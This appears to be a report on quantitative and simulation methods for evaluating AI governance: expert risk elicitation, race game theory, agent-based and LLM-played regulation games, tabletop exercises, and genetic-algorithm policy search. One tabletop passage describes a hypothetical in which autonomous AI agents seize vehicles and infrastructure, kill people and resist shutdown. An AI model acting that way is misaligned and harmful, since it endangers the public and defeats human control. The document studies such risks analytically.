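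The experts estimated the effect of measures as if they were already in place, so their estimates leave out the chance that a government passes a weak version or fails to enforce it. Their answers may also mix the effect of a policy with what its adoption suggests about the governments that adopt it. An expert told to assume that major economies screen DNA orders might infer that those governments take biosecurity seriously in other ways too, and lower their risk estimate partly for that reason.

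A later study by the same institute shows how inaccurate such estimates can be. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the results of a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025, including some models with their biological safeguards removed.

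| Group in the trial | Median forecast of success on all three tasks | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. Virologists made the worst predictions, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. After learning the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

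Experts have also underestimated AI progress. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Since experts have erred in both directions, an analyst can't correct their estimates just by lowering them all. The trial also measured how much AI helps novices, not how well safeguards stop them, and newer models may help much more.

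*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers far more risks in less detail. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise. The 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. They gave 18 risks at least a 10 per cent chance if no new measures were taken. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five stayed above 10 per cent, though all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

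Competition between developers, for instance, fell from 16.6 per cent to 10 or below, while five risks stayed above 10. Counting the risks below a threshold is crude, because a fall from 11 to 9 per cent counts as much as one from 20 to 6. The mitigations are also bundled together, so an adviser can't tell from the count which one to adopt. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

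*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines Bayesian networks with Delphi estimates from people and language models to calculate how much AI increases the expected harm from cyberattacks. An analyst needs such an estimate to work out how much of the increase a safeguard would prevent.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for how a developer releases its model. It multiplies the number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per successful attack, then scales the harm AI adds according to who can use the model. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected damage rises to $300 million, of which AI adds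 $200 million. If limiting access to vetted customers cuts the added damage to 40 per cent of that amount, AI adds $80 million.

In this invented example, the whole saving comes from the 40 per cent. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative and say their evidence is weakest on the effect of release conditions. For biological risks, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

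*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests measuring part of a policy's effect directly. A developer has testers look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards, records how long it takes to find them, and estimates how many would-be attackers would give up sooner. The developer then compares the remaining risk with the risk if the model had never been released.

Suppose a dangerous project takes 500 hours without AI, and ten novices a year would persist that long. With an unprotected model it takes 100 hours, and 60 would persist. If safeguards add 200 hours, perhaps 25 would. Assuming that each novice who persists is equally likely to succeed, the risk is 2.5 times as high with the protected model and six times as high with the unprotected model, compared with no AI. The developer can measure the added 200 hours by testing, but someone still has to estimate how many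 people would give up.

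## Simulating how governments and companies respond to one another

The calculations for the certification law held every other developer's behaviour fixed. In practice, a rival might slow down once it no longer fears losing a race, or hurry to win customers while its competitor waits for a certificate.

Suppose two companies each have a 0.5 probability of releasing a system early, and a government fines early release by the first company only. If nothing else changed, the fine would lower that company's probability to 0.3. The figures below, all invented, show how much depends on the second company:

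| How the second company reacts | First company | Second company | Expected early releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine, so nothing to react to | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ignores the first company | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Grows more careful when the first does | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Rushes when the first slows down | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.94 |

With the fine in place, the first company's probability of releasing early is p = 0.6q, where q is the second company's. A careful rival has q = 0.2 + 0.6p and an opportunistic one has q = 0.8 − 0.6p. Solving each pair of equations gives the last two rows. The fine halves the expected number of early releases when the rival is careful but barely changes it when the rival is opportunistic.

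These equations form a loop, which a Bayesian network can't represent. A modeller could avoid the loop by making a copy of each variable for every year, but would still have to know how the companies react. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) works out these reactions for firms that build products on another company's AI model. In its equations, a well-enforced safety rule for the firms also leads the model's supplier to invest more in safety.

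Analysts study such reactions in three ways:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Players, their options and a payoff for each combination of choices | Equilibria, in which no player gains by changing only its own choice | What players with those payoffs would do if they reasoned well |
| Evolutionary and agent-based models | Many actors, a starting mix of behaviour and rules for changing it | The share of actors behaving each way over time | Where those rules lead from that starting point |
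| Exercises with people | A written crisis, roles and participants | Recommendations and a record of the discussion | How those people reasoned about that crisis |

### A race in which knowing more can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

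For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3 and loses to a weaker team with a capability of 1.0 that lowers its safety to 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the more capable team had won. The larger μ is, the more skill matters and the less a team gains by lowering its safety.

A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

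In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n),

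up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
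| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because teams can use it to judge when lowering safety will help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by lowering its safety. When all the capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 1. The second team can overtake only if its safety level is more than 0.3 below the leader's. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to 0.3, so that overtaking would leave the second team with no safety at all. The leader wins, with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

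Ignorance is safest in every row, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and the teams are on fairly good terms, as in the last row.

The result is a warning about rules that make companies report their progress, but it isn't a case against transparency in general. The teams in the model learn about capabilities but can't inspect each other's safety measures or make a binding agreement. An inspection treaty would reveal both capabilities and safety measures. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs. They favour reducing enmity, for instance through joint projects, and encouraging teams to merge.

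### When two countries race

Two groups at RAND have since modelled the race as a contest between countries. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let each of two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less spending on reducing risk. One of the two is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a lower chance, x. Acceleration by either country reduces both payoffs by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

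With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, one country's expected payoffs are:

| Its choice | Cost 10, rival holds back | Cost 10, rival accelerates | Cost 30, rival holds back | Cost 30, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 34 | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerate | 66 | 50 | 46 | 30 |

At a cost of 10, accelerating pays whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50, although both would get 60 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 30, a country does best by matching its rival, so there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both accelerate. The switch comes where

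(0.5 − x) × (A − B) = c,

which is a cost of 16 in this example.

Two people who agree about everything except the risk can therefore disagree about what kind of treaty would work. If the cost is 10, a treaty has to punish cheating, because each side gains by breaking it. If the cost is 30, neither side wants to break the treaty as long as it believes the other will comply, so reliable inspections might be enough. The 2026 online post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* has sliders that let readers set their own probability of doom in such a game.

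Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the risk the same way. If they don't, one unworried government is enough to start the race. For example, if one government puts the cost at 10 and the other at 30, the first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second, expecting this, will accelerate too, because an outcome worth 30 is better for it than one worth 14.

The result also depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no further risk. If each country that accelerates instead lowers both countries' payoffs by 30, each loses 60 when both accelerate. A country whose rival accelerates then gets 0 by accelerating too and 14 by holding back, so holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that could change the game, along with the possibility that a country gains more by following than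 by leading.

They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with a probability p in each round that AGI doesn't arrive. Countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If each country commits to one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is a country's return per round when both hold back and F is its return when it alone accelerates. In the example with a cost of 10, the second bracket equals 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, C has to exceed F by only about 0.67. If the chance is 50 per cent, C has to exceed F by 6. So, in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

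*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a bleaker game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions that could support cooperation to prevent the spread of dangerous systems appear only when Root includes risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse, misalignment and that spread itself.

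In both analyses, cooperation depends heavily on how much danger the governments believe they share. Repeated interaction can support restraint in the game by Abraham and colleagues but makes rivalry worse in Root's. So even if countries in one model cooperate when they interact for long enough, those in another may not.

### Letting behaviour spread through a population

Governments may analyse a race carefully, but millions of users mostly copy what seems to work for others. Evolutionary models represent this copying by letting successful behaviour spread. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population of AI users and a population of developers that interact repeatedly. Developers build either safe AI or cheaper, unsafe AI. Some users always adopt the AI, some never do, and others check the developer's behaviour and stop using the product if it proves unsafe.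 Some of those who check do so less often once they have seen enough to trust or distrust the developer.

In the main simulations, a safe product is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. A developer earns 4 from each round in which a user adopts its product, and safety costs it 0.5. Each relationship lasts ten rounds. Regulation appears only as a penalty of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 for unsafe development. The cost of checking also varies.

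In the version with 100 users and 100 developers, one actor at a time compares its average payoff with that of another in its group and may copy the other's behaviour. The probability of copying is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × d)),

where d is how much better the other is doing. (Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) If the other earns 1 more, the probability is 52.5 per cent, only slightly better than a coin toss. Bad strategies can therefore spread by luck, as they can in real markets.

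With a penalty of 0.1, a developer selling to users who never check earns 3.9 per round from unsafe AI and 3.5 from safe AI. Users who check stop after the first unsafe round, so unsafe AI earns the developer an average of only 0.39 per round from them. If every user either always adopts or checks, unsafe AI earns more than safe AI once about 89 per cent of users have stopped checking. Users reach that point by behaving sensibly, because checking seems like a waste of money while every product is safe.

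In simulations of very large populations, again with a penalty of 0.1, developers soon all build safe AI when the cost of checking is low. At a cost of 0.5, behaviour goes in cycles: users check less, developers start building unsafe AI, users start checking again and developers return to safe AI. At a cost of 1, most users stop checking, developers switch to unsafe AI and users then abandon the technology.

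Bashir and colleagues conclude that a good outcome requires both a penalty larger than the cost of safety and a way of checking that users can afford. But in the run with cheap checking, safe development won with a penalty only a fifth of the cost of safety. Cheap checking can apparently make up for a weak penalty, at least when all the strategies start out equally common.

The starting point matters because the model can have more than one stable outcome. If unsafe AI harms users, a world where nobody adopts AI and developers build only unsafe systems is always stable. If the penalty for unsafe AI also exceeds the cost of safety, a world where everybody uses safe AI is stable too. A new law strict enough to preserve trust where people already use safe AI could therefore still fail to create trust where nobody uses AI.

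The model penalises every developer who sells an unsafe product, and it has no regulator that could be slow, underfunded or mistaken. If a real agency caught 40 per cent of offenders, a fine of 1 would cost an offender 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 that developers save by ignoring safety. The results show which quantities to compare and the direction of each one's effect, but they don't give a recommended fine in dollars because the payoffs are in arbitrary units.

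Agent-based models can include more detail by giving each actor its own size, costs and decision rules. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes one for AI regulation. The analyst would match the mix of actors to data on real organisations and describe the market, the technology and the existing rules. A policy would change the actors' costs or constraints. The simulation would then track harm, innovation and side effects such as companies moving to countries with laxer rules or only appearing to comply. The paper presents a design but no results, and finding the data would probably be the hardest part of carrying it out.

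### Language models as the actors

Instead of writing rules for each actor, researchers can ask a language model to play it. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play a regulator, a developer and a user. The user chooses whether to trust AI, the developer chooses whether to obey safety rules, and the regulator chooses whether to enforce them. In some games, the user can see the regulator's reputation and trusts AI only if the regulator is strict.

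Adoption gives each player a benefit of 4. Obeying the rules lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and a strict regulator fines a developer that breaks them 1.5. Strict regulation lowers the regulator's payoff by either 0.5 or 5, and the experimenters also varied the reward for catching an unsafe developer. They ran every game once with GPT-4o in all three roles and once with Mistral Large, both much older than today's leading models.

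The two models often behaved in opposite ways. When users could see the regulator's reputation in a single-round game, GPT-4o's players became more trusting and more law-abiding. Mistral's users mostly refused to adopt AI, its developers broke the rules and its regulators didn't enforce them. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first and then did so less and less, while cooperation among Mistral's players fell and then recovered.

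The payoffs don't explain all of this. When regulation had a low cost and reputation was visible, Mistral's user would have earned 4 and the other two players 3.5 each if the user had shown trust, the developer had obeyed and the regulator had enforced the rules. None of them could have gained by switching alone, yet they usually reached an outcome that gave everyone 0. When regulation cost 5 and reputation was hidden, Mistral's regulators tended to be strict with obedient developers, even though this earned them −1 and leniency would have earned them 4.

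Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes absorbed from their training data, and compare using a different model to using a different sample of people in an experiment. When the researchers gave the players explicit personalities, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, the two models gave more similar results.

The wording of the instructions may matter as well. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), a related study that adds commentators who investigate developers' claims, uses a prompt that describes self-regulation as "allowing faster progress" and verification as a way "to ensure safety". A model might respond to those phrases as much as to any payoff. An analyst who uses language models as actors should at least repeat the simulation with several models and several neutral wordings. If the policy's effect changes direction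 across these runs, the simulation is better evidence about the models than about regulation.

### Putting officials in a crisis

Exercises with people are useful when nobody knows enough to write down the options or the payoffs. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of "Day After" simulations for policymakers, companies, academics and foreign partners. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the format, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours discussing an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. After they recommend a response, they receive worse news and must decide again. Notetakers record what the group argued about and what it wished the government had prepared.

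*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest set of games with published details, in which 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts took part in ten runs of the same scenario. Somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' advice repeatedly depended on a few judgements. They disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or transforms them, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. They also debated what would deter an attacker or escalate the conflict, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

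In Robot Insurgency, a game that Smith and colleagues ran four times, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Every group argued about who was responsible. Players wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI system had acted on its own. A government can't easily do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. In the second turn, players learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. Many doubted that the government could shut down the affected machines, or even knew which ones to shut down first.

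The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to the race models. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, then a US company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up US development or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the US lead in return for an understanding with China. In the terms used by Abraham and colleagues, the first group thought A − B was large, while the second thought c was large.

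These discussions give an analyst variables and options that a desk study might miss. Robot Insurgency, for example, suggests adding a variable for whether the government can identify an attacker within days, with an arrow to its choice between confronting China and cooperating with it. But the exercises don't provide a probability for that variable. All four groups asked for better ways to identify attackers, but RAND had withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn. Players facing an AI-designed virus were also likely to ask for biological surveillance. RAND chose these crises because they seemed worth preparing for, so we can't estimate how often one would happen by running it ten times.

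The choice of players can also affect the results. In the third run of Robot Insurgency, only one of the 12 participants was a current or former government official, and nine were junior analysts. In the fourth, all 11 had worked in government. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which would make it hard to explain any differences between the groups' conclusions. Exercises in other countries could show which concerns are specifically American. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played members of their own cabinets.

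The Day After format also leaves out the reactions that game theorists study. RAND writes the scenario in advance, and no participant can choose unexpected moves for China or the AI company. To study how Beijing might respond to a US shutdown of data centres, an analyst would need a second team to play China and a scenario that changed with both teams' decisions.

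## Searching for policy packages

Games and simulations can test a policy that somebody has already chosen. Choosing a policy is harder when it can combine many measures. Two measures allow four packages: neither, either one alone, or both. Each further measure doubles the number, so 31 measures allow 2³¹, or more than two billion. An analyst who examined one package per second would need 68 years to examine them all.

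Rating the 31 measures separately would be quicker, but it would miss any effects they have on one another. Suppose labels on AI-written articles lower a harm by 0.2 points and media literacy lessons lower it by 0.1. Together they might lower it by 0.6, because pupils learn to look for the labels. Two fact-checking rules might overlap, so that adding the second achieves almost nothing.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) searches for policy packages against three harms from generative AI in the news media: political manipulation (31 candidate measures), unemployment (16) and sensationalism (26).

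### Scoring a package

The measures came from members of the public. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 40 people in the United States read short stories about harms from AI and said who should do what to prevent them. Another 86 people rated their agreement with each measure from 1 to 7 and its priority from 1 to 3. A measure's public support is its average agreement rating multiplied by its average priority rating. Bans and strict limits on AI had the least support. Both groups came from an online survey platform, and neither was a representative sample.

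In the 2026 study, the four authors rated the cost of each measure themselves, from 1 (manageable within existing budgets) to 3 (substantial new funding or a major change in operations). If any of them marked a measure as legally or technically unworkable, it was excluded from every search that took cost into account. This left 22 measures against political manipulation, which can be combined into about 4.2 million packages.

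To estimate harm reduction, they adapted a method that Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had tried on the transparency article of the EU's AI Act. A language model takes a story set in 2029 in which the harm occurs and rewrites it as if the policy had become law. In 2024, people rated both versions. A search needs far more ratings than people could provide, so in 2026 OpenAI's o3-mini did both the rewriting and the rating. It rated severity (how bad the harm is) and magnitude (how many people it could affect) from 1 to 5. Each package had three stories, and its harm reduction was the average over them of

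0.65 × fall in severity + 0.35 × fall in magnitude.

The score for the whole package is

F = α·M − β·C + γ·D,

where M is harm reduction, C is the total cost of the measures and D is their average public support. The weights α, β and γ express how much the user cares about each. Because the three quantities have different units, Barnett and colleagues first rescaled them using 1,000 random packages, so that each quantity counts in standard deviations above or below the average package.

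### How a genetic algorithm searches

A genetic algorithm imitates evolution. It represents each package as a row of digits, with 1 for a measure in the package and 0 for one that isn't. The search for packages against political manipulation began with 201 random rows.

The algorithm produces the next generation from pairs of parents, which it picks at random in a step called selection. Packages with higher scores are more likely to be picked. If four packages score 4, 3, 2 and 1, their chances are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent.

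In crossover, which happens to 80 per cent of pairs, the parents exchange a stretch of digits. Here two packages drawn from eight possible measures exchange their third to fifth digits:

```
Parents:    11 010 010     00 101 101
Offspring:  11 101 010     00 010 101
```

Crossover can combine good sets of measures that arose in different packages. Mutation then gives each digit a 3 per cent chance of flipping, which adds or removes a measure. With 22 measures, this changes about half of all offspring. Without mutation, a measure missing from every package could never return. The algorithm also copies the three best packages unchanged into the next generation, and it stops after a set number of generations without improvement.

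The search may still miss the best package by settling on one that no small change would improve, even though a very different package would score higher. Barnett and colleagues ran the search more than once for each setting and often got different packages with similar scores. About two-thirds of the final packages were unique, and the researchers regard this variety as a useful starting point for deliberation. A run for one harm and one set of weights cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days.

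They leave comparisons with simpler methods to future work. A simpler method would probably have been enough for some settings. Only 253 packages contain just one or two of the 22 workable measures, so a program could rate all of them with little more computation than the first generation takes.

### What the search selected

These are the results for seven sets of weights, averaged over the three harms:

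| Weight on harm, cost, support | Number of measures | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |

Three measures achieve 95 per cent of the fall in severity that eleven achieve. This may be because a few good measures produce most of the reduction. It may also be because the ratings don't capture the benefit of a large package, since the stories are only about 300 words long and have little room to show eleven laws making a difference.

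When cost had no weight, two-thirds of the final packages contained at least one measure that Barnett and colleagues had judged unworkable. One package against sensationalism had 12 measures, and four were unworkable, including a law against using AI to misrepresent facts. The authors recommend excluding such measures from the start.

With equal weights, the package chosen against political manipulation was a single measure, that technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data. This measure alone seems unlikely to do much about manipulation. It had the highest public support of the 31 measures, and the scoring formula makes that a large advantage.

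### A formula that favours small packages

The formula adds up the measures' costs but averages their support. The data-transparency measure has a support score of 19.74 and a cost of 2. The next most popular measure, transparency by news publishers about using AI in stories, has a support score of 18.90 and a cost of 1, the lowest possible. Adding it to the package raises the total cost from 2 to 3 and lowers the average support from 19.74 to 19.32. Even a low-cost, very popular measure can therefore make the package worse on both cost and support, and only a large enough fall in harm can make up for it.

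Barnett and colleagues averaged support because a sum would have favored packages that included every measure. It might be better to add up how far each measure's support is above or below a neutral score, so that popular measures raise a package's score and unpopular ones lower it. However, cost affects package size more than averaging does. When support had half the weight and cost had none, packages contained seven measures on average.

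Rescaling makes a small lead in support count for more than a minister who set equal weights would probably expect. In a random package of about seven measures, popular and unpopular ones largely cancel out, so average support varies little from one package to another, while total cost varies much more. Because the formula measures both in standard deviations, a small lead in support has a large effect on the score. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that the data-transparency measure's lead of 0.84 points in support is worth about four times as much as its extra point of cost.

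The four authors agreed only moderately on the cost scores, and they counted only the burden on whoever the measure names. Requiring news publishers to fact-check all stories costs 3, but having the government order publishers and technology companies to check facts costs 1, because the government doesn't do the checking. A search that minimises this kind of cost will tend to choose measures that shift the burden to somebody else. Similar measures also received very different scores. A government campaign about the harms of AI costs 1 on the list for political manipulation, while a national campaign about the harms of AI-generated news is rated unworkable on the list for sensationalism.

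### What the ratings measure

To test o3-mini's ratings, Barnett and colleagues asked 109 people to each rate six of 18 stories. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for magnitude and 0.62 for plausibility. In a larger set of 234 stories, each rated by six or seven people, the raters hardly agreed with one another (their reliability score was 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

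Both results can be true, because averaging cancels out individual differences. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the reliability of an average over k people is

k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r).

With r at 0.07, the reliability of the average rating is 0.31 for six people and 0.73 for 36, roughly the number who rated each of the 18 stories. A model can therefore predict the average rating fairly well but most individual readers' ratings badly. The average also doesn't show how much people disagree about a package, and the same is true of averages of experts' risk estimates.

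The test used only eighteen stories, so a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. The test also compared stories about three different harms, whereas the search compares different packages applied to the same stories. A model might correctly rate a story about manipulation as worse than one about unemployment and still be poor at telling two packages apart.

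Even accurate ratings would measure only how harmful a story seems to readers. In one story, Jenna has lost her journalism job to AI. The search produced a proposal that publishers strengthen the human element in journalism and limit their use of AI. In the rewritten story, Jenna enjoys the newspaper's warm, human writing but still doesn't work there. A reader could easily find this version less severe, although Jenna is no better off. Other rewrites are less comforting. In one, a headline claiming that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight still appears in a reporter's news feed after eight measures against political manipulation.

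The instructions to the model also contain beliefs about what works. The rating prompt says that labels people overlook are weak protection, and the rewriting prompt forbids resolving the harm. Someone who expects labels to work well would have to change the prompts as well as the weights, since the weights cover only what a user values. An analyst could write a version of the prompts for each worldview and see which measures the search selects with every version.

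o3-mini's ratings may also overstate the size of the reductions. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, human raters judged that the EU's transparency article lowered severity by 0.38 points on average and by 0.67 for political manipulation. In the 2026 study, o3-mini's severity ratings fell by 1.28 points even for packages with about one measure. The policies differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that o3-mini exaggerates. Barnett and colleagues point out that exaggerating every package's effect equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

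Searching for the highest score introduces its own bias, because it favors packages whose rating errors happen to make them look better. Suppose 1,000 packages would each lower severity by exactly 1 point, and the ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best-looking package would then appear to lower severity by about 2 points. Rating the winning packages again on new stories would remove most of this bias.

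The stories also assume that the measures are in force and leave out how companies would respond. Other search methods score policies on simulated actors who can react, like those in the previous section. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), each hospital policy is a short computer program. A language model proposes changes to the program, and a simulation tests each new version on healthcare providers who adapt to the new rules. *PolicySim* (2026) uses simulated users to look for better ways to intervene on social media platforms. Its search method, a contextual bandit, divides its trials between interventions that have worked well so far and ones whose effects are still uncertain. These methods can reveal evasion that a story would leave out, but only if the simulated actors behave like real ones.

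### Setting weights or showing the trade-offs

Barnett and colleagues fix the weights before the search, which they argue makes users state their priorities openly. The main alternative is to search for the whole Pareto frontier, the set of packages that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, and let the user choose from it. Genetic algorithms such as the widely used NSGA-II can also search for a frontier.

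Here is an invented choice among four packages:

| Package | Cost | Harm reduction | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 1.3 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| D | 4 | 1.2 | No, because B is cheaper and more effective |

If policy packages are scored by harm reduction minus w times cost, A beats B whenever w is above 0.15, and C beats B whenever w is below 0.35. Every w meets at least one of these conditions, so B never has the highest score. But a government with a budget of 4 can't afford C and might well prefer B to A.

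This happens because B lies below the straight line between A and C. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that changing the weights can reach every point on a frontier that bulges outwards, but only the two ends of one that curves inwards. The problem is common with policy packages because each measure is either in or out, which leaves gaps. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) proves that for one family of yes-or-no problems, even infinitely many sets of weights would miss part of the frontier. *CENTRY* (2026), a mathematical model of AI risk and regulation, similarly shows that positive weights always lead to a regulatory rule on the frontier, but that some rules on the frontier may be unreachable with any weights.

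A frontier with three or more goals can contain hundreds of packages, too many for a committee to discuss, and someone still has to decide which goals to include. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, argue that no method of policy analysis is free of values, and that analysts should make their choices visible so that others can contest them. This applies to choosing the goals for a frontier as much as to choosing a set of weights.

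Conservation planners have tried a compromise called the reference point method. *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (2016) argues that weights are hard for decision-makers to interpret and tend to favour extreme solutions. The planner instead sets a target for each goal, the program finds the package on the frontier that comes closest to those targets, and the planner adjusts them after seeing the result. In the example above, a planner who asked for a cost of 3 and a harm reduction of 1.5 would probably be offered B.

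Showing the frontier seems the better default when groups have different worldviews. Each group can mark the package its own weights would select, and everyone can then look at the packages in between. A package like B, which a search with fixed weights would never return, may be the only one all the groups can accept.

### Can simulated experts fill in the scores?

Four authors are a small panel for judging the cost of 31 measures, but larger panels are slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether language models could replace the experts. One language model plays five experts, such as a malware specialist and a threat analyst, who give written reasons for their judgments and revise them, as in a usual Delphi study.

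The researchers first tested the method on questions with known answers. The simulated experts predicted how often an AI agent succeeds on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both older than today's leading models, the predictions correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results. The models' uncertainty estimates were less accurate, and their stated ranges contained the true answer in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

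Lorenz and Fritz then used simulated experts to repeat three studies that had used human ones. In one study, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on how likely attackers were to develop working malware with AI help. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one panel's. Across the three studies, the simulated experts mostly agreed with the human experts, but they diverged on open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, and on questions about the distant future.

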